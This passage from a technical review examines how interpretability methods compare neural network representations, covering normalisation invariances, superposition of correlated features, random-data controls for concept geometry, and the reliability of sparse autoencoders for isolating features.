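| Queries and keys in a basic attention head | Any invertible matrix on the keys, with its inverse transpose on the queries | Can change |
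| Residual stream with root-mean-square normalisation before every reader | Rotations and one common scale | Unchanged up to scale |

The residual stream is the vector to which every block of a transformer adds its output. Because all blocks share it, any change of coordinates must be the same throughout the network. Root-mean-square normalisation divides this vector by a multiple of its length. A matrix that stretches some directions more than others would change that length by a different factor for each input, and no fixed change to later weights could undo this. The only changes of coordinates that can leave the network's output the same are therefore rotations and a common scaling, which preserve the cosine between any two vectors. Standard layer normalisation first subtracts the mean over units, so changes to that mean also leave the output the same. Subtracting the mean before measuring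 distances removes the effect of these changes.

Cain's objection is therefore much weaker for residual streams than for the small networks he tested. But normalisation doesn't make every distance meaningful, because activations may vary widely along a direction that later weights ignore, and this variation still adds to the distances.

Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening multiplies the activations by $C^{-1/2}$, which gives them unit variance in every direction. In his digit classifier, the variances along the principal axes ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. Whitening makes comparisons independent of the original coordinates, but it gives minor directions as much weight as major ones, and the participation ratio of any full-rank layer then equals its number of units. Whitening also can't distinguish two features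 from three in the two-unit example, because the covariance is already the identity.

### Correlated features in superposition

To find out whether training arranges features at random, researchers need a network whose features they know. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built one from Wikipedia text. Each feature stands for one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and is 1 if that word appears anywhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The correlations between features therefore come from real text. A small network compresses the feature vector $z$ to $m$ units and rebuilds it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top Az+b)$, where $b$ is a bias.

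In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, interference is mostly noise that a network has to filter out, but Prieto and colleagues found that it can also help. When "December" appears in text, its overlap with "Christmas" increases the reconstructed value of "Christmas". This increase is usually right because the words tend to occur together.

Without the ReLU, the best $A^\top A$ is the projection onto the $m$ principal axes along which the features vary most. If the features vary in only $m$ dimensions, the reconstruction is perfect even when $n$ is larger. For example, suppose every text mentions exactly one of three seasons. Two units can encode the seasons with directions 120° apart, each of length $\sqrt{2/3}$. Any two texts about different seasons are then $\sqrt2$ apart in both feature space and activation space, so superposition doesn't distort their distances. But if the three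 features were independent, the same directions would give a text that mentioned all the seasons the same activations as one that mentioned none.

Prieto and colleagues also explain when training is likely to favour such arrangements. Filtering noise requires directions of about unit length, so the squared weights sum to about $n$, while the projection requires a sum of only $m$. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the projection, especially when there are few units.

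Their experiments support this. With 200 units, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 units but returned when the researchers added weight decay. With 1,000 units, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order, as the months did in a principal component analysis of the text data. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

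Both mechanisms can occur in one network. In the 800-unit network, linear decoding met a threshold of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear step to meet it. "Beatles" had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on ordinary text but close to zero when it was the only active word. Related words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the texts that contained it.

These networks are much simpler than language models, and Prieto and colleagues don't fully explain when each mechanism dominates. Still, their results make it doubtful that correlated features are encoded randomly, and more likely that different networks learn similar overlaps, which raises RSA and CKA. Correcting the participation ratio for random mixing can also produce an error. If features vary equally in 50 dimensions and a layer of 100 units preserves all of them by projection, the measured participation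 ratio is correctly 50, but the correction would raise it to 100.

### Circles of days and months

The Apollo Research essay argues that the superposition hypothesis does not explain such arrangements. The hypothesis usually holds that directions overlap only because the layer lacks room for them to be perpendicular, so the particular overlaps should carry no meaning. But other researchers had found days of the week and months of the year arranged in order around circles in language models. The essay also cites the rich structure visible in two-dimensional maps of feature directions, and feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one feature with several related ones.

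Apollo Research proposes a test of whether a list of features fully explains an activation space. Suppose someone builds a new space where the same features are active on the same inputs but point in random directions. Apollo Research argues that this space would contain less relevant information than the original and be harder for a model to use, so the list does not fully explain the original space.

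A later reviewer agreed with the essay's main point but objected to its suggestion that one could simply add the correlations between features to the description. The reviewer thought that the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves and already contains everything interesting. The circle of months supports this view, since Prieto and colleagues obtained it from word correlations alone.

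Other structures don't come from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the relative position of two US cities, such as north-west, using each pair only once so that no pair appeared more often than another. The network still learned a map. Linear probes trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average $R^2$ of 0.98. The researchers call each coordinate a value-coding feature because the network encodes a continuous quantity, not just whether something is present. The full network's accuracy was 98%. It fell to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

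Two continuous features explain the map almost entirely, but it could be mistaken for 1,000 city features in overlapping directions. We can't tell which description is right from the distances between the points. To distinguish them, Prieto and colleagues recommend checking whether the pattern matches how often the supposed features occur together, which requires data about the inputs as well as the activations.

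### Controls with random data

Some apparent structure would arise from any data. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) began this dispute with *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the unembedding vectors of Google's Gemma-2B, the learned weights that turn the model's final activations into a score for each token. They whitened these vectors and estimated a vector for each concept from a list of words. They reported that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is perpendicular to the vector for "animal", and that the vectors for categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon.

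In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the animal categories with five lists of unrelated objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and again found perpendicular differences and polytopes. They also found the same shapes for real animal categories when they used a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

High dimensionality accounts for much of this. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and whitening brings vectors even closer to perpendicular. A handful of points in so many dimensions will also almost always be the corners of a polytope, because one of them is very unlikely to fall inside the shape formed by the others.

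Nested word lists have a further effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates it with invented categories for words whose vectors are perpendicular. Let words $a$, $b$ and $c$ be "bleggs", and let $a$ also be a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its words' unit vectors, the inner product of "blegg" with "lant" is $\frac13$, and so is that of "blegg" with itself. The difference between "lant" and "blegg" is therefore exactly perpendicular to "blegg". (Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, for which this inner product is −2, but averages have the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.)

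*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, presented joy and sadness as perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied under the post that the plot did not use an estimate of the vector for joy. With that estimate, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and its difference from joy was 0.68, so neither pair was perpendicular.

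Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and described new ones. When the researchers replaced the true parent concept with a random one, the cosines were no longer zero, so high dimensionality alone did not explain the result. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among words but kept the nested lists, the differences were still perpendicular. They then estimated the parent and child vectors from separate words, and only the real vectors kept the effect.

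The invented words show why this last test is informative. If "blegg" is the average of only $b$ and $c$, and "lant" is still $a$, the cosine between "blegg" and the difference is −0.58 instead of 0. It would be 0 only if $a$ extended as far along the "blegg" direction as the average of $b$ and $c$ does. With real words, a cosine of 0 would mean that an "animal" direction estimated from some animals applies equally to others.

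Park's new baselines support the claim about hierarchy better than the claim about polytopes. Park replied that the contribution on polytopes was to give each concept vector a definite length, from which the polytope follows. Park added that words should in theory gather at the polytope's corners, but in practice they were somewhat scattered. A commenter on the earlier post drew random words from Gemma's vocabulary and also found polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. A polytope's size may therefore help distinguish real categories from random ones, even though its shape does not.

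The same caution applies to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which found that child and parent concepts had an average cosine of 0.72 and that their difference was perpendicular to the parent at every layer. Together, these results imply that parent vectors are about 72% as long as child vectors. If each parent vector is an average that includes the child's examples, averaging could produce both results. Estimating parents and children from separate examples would rule out this explanation.

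*Context Is King* (2026) applied a stricter control to circles. It gave language models scrambled orders for the days, months and other cyclic concepts, then used RSA to compare the resulting geometry with each imposed order. The baseline shuffled the labels on the model's actual vectors 2,000 times, which preserves every angle and length. For concepts with twelve members, no shuffle matched the imposed order as well as the true labels did. For the seven days, the reported p-values were at most 0.008. This is close to the lowest possible value of about 0.003, because 14 of the 5,040 orders are rotations or reflections of the same circle. The vectors retained almost none of the natural order, so a calendar circle found with one set of prompts may not be present with another.

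## Does isolating the features first give a better estimate?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to list the features active on each input, so they can compare the lists instead of the mixed activations. This often works in simulations with known features, but the evidence from trained networks is harder to interpret.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

A TopK sparse autoencoder first multiplies an activation vector $y$ by an encoder matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each entry of a code. The code usually has more entries than the layer has units. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A decoder matrix then turns the sparse code $\hat z$ back into an estimate of the activations:

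$$\hat z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one code entry, so the decoder corresponds to the encoding matrix $A$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the average reconstruction error $\|y-\hat y\|^2$, often with an extra term that revives entries that never activate. This loss does not compare $\hat z$ with the true features.

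The layer with feature directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ shows why that matters. Suppose the encoder and decoder both use exactly these directions, with no biases and $k=1$. Input 3 has activations $(3,4)$, for which the encoder gives 3, 4 and 5. The autoencoder keeps only the largest value, 5, and the decoder correctly returns $5\cdot(0.6,0.8)=(3,4)$. Input 4 contains features 1 and 2 and has activations $(5,5)$, for which the encoder gives 5, 5 and 7. The autoencoder keeps the 7, which belongs to feature 3, so the code contains the wrong feature. The reconstruction is still close, at $(4.2,5.6)$, with a squared error of only 2% of the activations' squared length. The codes for inputs 3 and 4 are 2 apart, although the true feature vectors are 8.66 apart.

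### Toy networks with known features

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested whether isolating features helps when two networks arrange the same features differently. Their main score, soft-matching, pairs units across the networks instead of comparing distances. It computes the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other over the same inputs, then finds the pairing with the highest average correlation. If the networks differ in size, a unit can divide its weight among several units in the other network.

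Mixing features within units lowers this score. A unit that carries three independent features in equal parts has a correlation of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a unit that carries one of them. If one network pairs its features as (1,2), (3,4) and so on, and the other as (2,3), (4,5) and so on, the best-matching units across the two networks correlate at 0.5.

However, soft-matching can also fall without superposition. The earlier 45° rotation of two perpendicular feature directions lowers it from 1 to 0.71 but doesn't affect RSA or CKA. A higher soft-matching score after isolation therefore shows that the units were mixed, but not that the mixing had distorted the geometry.

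The toy networks compressed 64 features, each active on 10% of inputs, into 8, 16 or 32 units. At each size, Longon and colleagues trained two networks from different random starts. Their weights showed that the two networks arranged the same features differently, and almost every unit correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder with a 64-entry code on each network and matched code entries instead of units. The score rose sharply for 16 and 32 units, coming close to 1 for 32, but fell for 8 units.

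They suspect that the 8-unit networks shared too few features. The networks may also have been too small for their features to be recovered. With 6.4 features active on average, the compressed-sensing scale $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 15 units, which is between the 8 units that failed and the two larger sizes that succeeded.

Longon and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's. Only the source network's features need isolating for this, because the regression can recombine them into the target's units. Predicting the target's units from the source's autoencoder codes generally worked better than predicting them from the source's units. Predicting codes from codes worked worse than predicting units from units except in the 32-unit toy networks, probably because the errors of the two autoencoders accumulate.

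Liu and colleagues first tested an easier case in which training had access to the true features, $z$. They simulated 1,024 features with 32 or 64 active, and trained an encoding matrix and an encoder together so that the encoder's output matched $z$. Pairs trained from different random starts learned different encodings, and regression between their raw activations fit worse as compression increased. Regression from one network's recovered features to the other's activations had an $R^2$ near 1 down to about $k\ln(n/k)$ units, or 111 and 177 units for the two sparsity levels. For unrelated random encodings of those sizes, the raw $R^2$ would be about 0.11 and 0.17.

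Part of this result is guaranteed, because the second network's activations are a linear function of $z$, so any accurate copy of $z$ must predict them. The experiment also shows that a very simple encoder can produce such a copy. The 32 largest of 1,024 uniform draws typically lie between 0.97 and 1, which made the task easier because the encoder mostly had to identify which features were active, not how strong they were.

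The best evidence for isolating the features first is the unsupervised test by Liu and colleagues. They trained one autoencoder on each network's activations, without access to the true features or the other network, and used regression to compare the two codes. The $R^2$ was well above the value for the raw activations and approached the supervised result once the layer had enough units. The number of predictors can't explain this, since 1,024 unrelated predictors would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.125 even on the 8,192 inputs used for fitting.

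This seems to contradict the poor code-to-code regressions of Longon and colleagues. A likely reason is that their smaller toy networks dropped many features, and different ones in each network, whereas a random encoding keeps all of them. Liu and colleagues also set the length of the code to the true number of features and $k$ to the true number active. Nobody knows either number for a trained network, and they did not test the effect of wrong guesses.

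### Trained image networks and brain recordings

The true features of a trained network are unknown, so researchers can only check whether scores rise as expected under superposition. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts, using a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). In the transformer, replacing units with code entries raised the soft-matching score at both depths tested, and more at the deeper one. In ResNet50, it raised the score in a deep layer but lowered it in an intermediate one. They suggest that deeper layers encode sparser features and so use more superposition. This would be consistent with the results, but they did not measure superposition independently at either depth.

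They also predicted fMRI responses in high-level visual areas of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. Using codes instead of units improved the prediction by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer in the first participant, and results were similar in the other three. The autoencoders were trained without brain data, so they can't have been fitted to the fMRI responses.

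As a control, Longon and colleagues ran autoencoders with the same architecture but random, untrained weights. This addresses the concern that any longer, sparser code would raise the scores, but not the possibility that training helps in ways other than isolating features. A trained code is a nonlinear function of the activations, fitted to the data, and might predict another system better for that reason alone. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders may have constructed new representations instead of disentangling existing ones.

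### Joint training on DINO and CLIP

This worry is more serious for the comparison that Liu and colleagues ran on CLIP and DINO, a vision model trained without labels. For each pair of layers $a$ and $b$, they trained two autoencoders with a shared code by minimising

$$\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}}\big\|y_i-D_i\,\mathrm{TopK}(E_jy_j)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $E_j$ is the encoder for layer $j$ and $D_i$ the decoder for layer $i$. The code had twice as many entries as the layer had units, with 64 active. They then scored how well a linear regression from layer $a$'s code predicted layer $b$'s activations, and compared this with a regression from layer $a$'s raw activations. In most cases the code did better.

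The loss terms with $i\ne j$ train each layer's code to predict the other layer's activations through a linear map, which is almost exactly what the score measures. The raw activations are not trained this way. The path from $y_a$ through the code to $y_b$ is a neural network with one hidden layer, so it should beat linear regression whenever the two layers are nonlinearly related, whatever the cause.

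Suppose layer $a$ has a single unit with activation $x$, symmetric around zero, and layer $b$ has a single unit with activation $|x|$. Linear regression from $a$ to $b$ explains none of the variance in $b$. A code with two entries, one holding $x$ when $x$ is positive and the other holding $-x$ when $x$ is negative, reconstructs both layers exactly and scores 1. The scores are the same whether we describe this as two features in superposition in one unit or as one feature whose magnitude layer $b$ computes.

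The higher scores are still evidence of a nonlinear relation between the two layers. If the layers' activations were jointly normal, no code computed from one could predict the other better than linear regression does. Sparse features in superposition would produce a nonlinear relation, but so would other things.

Liu and colleagues computed the scores on 10,000 images held out from training, which rules out memorisation. They also repeated the comparison with the autoencoders' reconstructions as targets. These reconstructions are linear functions of a sparse code, so they are in superposition by construction, and the code again did better. This confirms that the method gives a gain when superposition is present, but not that the gain would disappear when superposition is absent.

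Three further controls would help:

- Autoencoders trained separately on each layer, as in their own simulations, would remove the overlap between the loss and the score.
- Random autoencoders of the same size would show how much comes from the longer code.
- An ordinary network with the same number of hidden units but no sparsity limit would show whether sparse features matter at all. If it predicted equally well, a general nonlinear relation would be enough to explain the gain.

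The number of comparisons also overstates the evidence. Liu and colleagues report 630 pairs of layers, which is the number of ways to pair 36 layers. If 12 of those layers are from DINO and 24 are from CLIP, only 288 pairs compare the two models, and the other 342 compare layers within the same model.

The paper's abstract extends the finding to language models, but the main text and appendices contain no language-model experiment. Liu and colleagues list evaluating only vision encoders as a limitation. The paper therefore does not test whether isolation reveals hidden similarity between language models.

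### Different features from the same activations

Isolation also introduces an arbitrary element, because the features found depend on the autoencoder's random initialization. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the entries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared, compared with 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B.

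Training more autoencoders only slowly raised the share of entries with a counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer codes and larger values of $k$ reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders that penalize the sum of the activations instead of using TopK were more stable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement when they trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on a layer of GPT-2. An average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable entries were active less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

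Together, the unstable entries spanned a subspace with fewer effective dimensions than that of the stable entries, and roughly the same subspace appeared in each run, so they weren't random directions either. To explain this, Gerasimov and colleagues simulated 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the other 20 in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well, as with the two or three features in a two-unit layer. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

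Even the stable entries can give unreliable angles between features. A cosine of 0.7 allows two "matching" directions to be 46° apart. If two features each shift by that much between runs, the angle between them can change by about 90°. When features lie in a shared plane, the plane is reproducible, but the individual angles may not be.

Feature splitting makes the estimate also depend on the length of the code. If a short code represents a blue boat and a blue car with the same "blue" entry at strength 5, that entry contributes 25 to their inner product. If a longer code has separate entries for "blue boat" and "blue car", those entries contribute 0. Paulo and Belrose also describe absorption, in which a specific entry prevents a general one from activating. An entry for words that start with L may stay at zero on "lion" because another entry already covers that word, so the codes for "lion"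 and "lamp" no longer share the L entry. Neither problem necessarily increases the reconstruction error.

Changing the architecture doesn't avoid such choices. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every type of sparse autoencoder builds in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these assumptions limit which concepts the autoencoder can detect.

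### Curved structures spread over many entries

Isolating the features can even destroy geometry that was plain in the raw activations. Suppose a layer places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring months are 0.52 apart and opposite months are 2 apart. An autoencoder with one entry per month can reconstruct every point perfectly with a single active entry. But every pair of months is $\sqrt2$ apart in its code, so January is as far from February as from July. The circular arrangement remains only in the angles between the decoder's directions.

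Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this shattering in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. They describe two other regimes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the whole structure and acts as coordinates for it. In dilution, many partly redundant entries cover overlapping regions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* places dilution conceptually between the other two.

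To see when each occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and added four shapes together for each input. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 entries and values of $k$ from 3 to 25 on these activations. To test for compact capture, they checked how well they could rebuild one shape's contribution from about as many chosen entries as the shape's subspace has dimensions.

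As $k$ increased, the autoencoders moved from shattering through capture to dilution. The capture score peaked near $k=4$, which is lower than one would expect given that four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average. Even the best autoencoder therefore probably captured the shapes incompletely. Entries belonging to the same shape formed the clearest groups around $k=8$ to 16. The best $k$ depends on how many shapes are present and how many dimensions each needs, which an investigator wouldn't know in advance.

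Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for days, years, colours, temperatures and other continuous concepts, and trained five types of autoencoder. Rebuilding a concept's curve took far more entries than the curve has dimensions. Among the entries for years, some responded to the last digit and so activated once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

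The curves were more reproducible than the entries. Decoder directions from different autoencoders matched only weakly, but their codes for points on the same curve agreed closely. This is consistent with the stable subspaces in GPT-2 and suggests comparing groups of entries instead of single ones. To find the groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which entries activate together or exclude one another. In a small test with nine entries from three concepts, the model separated the concepts clearly, but the cosines between decoder directions did not. So an investigator can't assume that entries belong to the same structure because the angles between their decoder directions are small.

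### Matching the method to the question

Isolating features first has no advantage for estimating distances among activations, and it introduces error. For example, the GPT-2 autoencoders with $k=64$ left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Isolating features is worthwhile only for studying the features themselves.

Three checks can expose most of the errors described so far. The first is to vary the number of channels. If the estimates keep changing as channels are added, there are too few channels. If the estimates stabilize, any remaining error is a bias, such as the one that positive weights cause when the mean has not been removed.

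A second check is to repeat the measurement with new random projections. The spread between repetitions estimates the random error without requiring the full activations. With electrodes, whose weights are fixed, comparing two halves of the channels gives a rougher estimate of this error.

The third test is to plant known features by adding chosen directions to the recorded activations, on chosen inputs and at chosen strengths, and then run the whole analysis on the result. If two planted directions are 60° apart, the recovered directions should have a cosine of 0.5. To test a measure of shared features, one can plant some features in both networks and others in only one. A failure counts against the method, but a success is weaker evidence because it covers only features like the planted ones. The planted set should therefore include rare features, features confined to a plane, and at least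 one curve.

| Question | Do pooled or raw activations suffice? | Main assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances among activations | Yes, both | For pooled channels, independent weights with mean zero, or positive weights after mean removal | Vary the number of channels and repeat with fresh projections |
| Global dimensionality | Yes for the activations, after correcting for few inputs and channels; for the features, only well below the number of units | Randomly sampled units or channels; for features, a nearly random encoding | Vary the numbers of inputs and channels; the corrected estimate should stay constant |
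| Shared feature content | No, because raw scores also depend on the encoding | Sparse features, enough units to recover them, and separately trained autoencoders | Plant shared and unshared features; repeat with random autoencoders |
| Angles between features | No, because the directions have to be found first | Sparse features whose directions recur closely and are not confined to a shared plane | Plant directions at known angles; retrain from several random starts |
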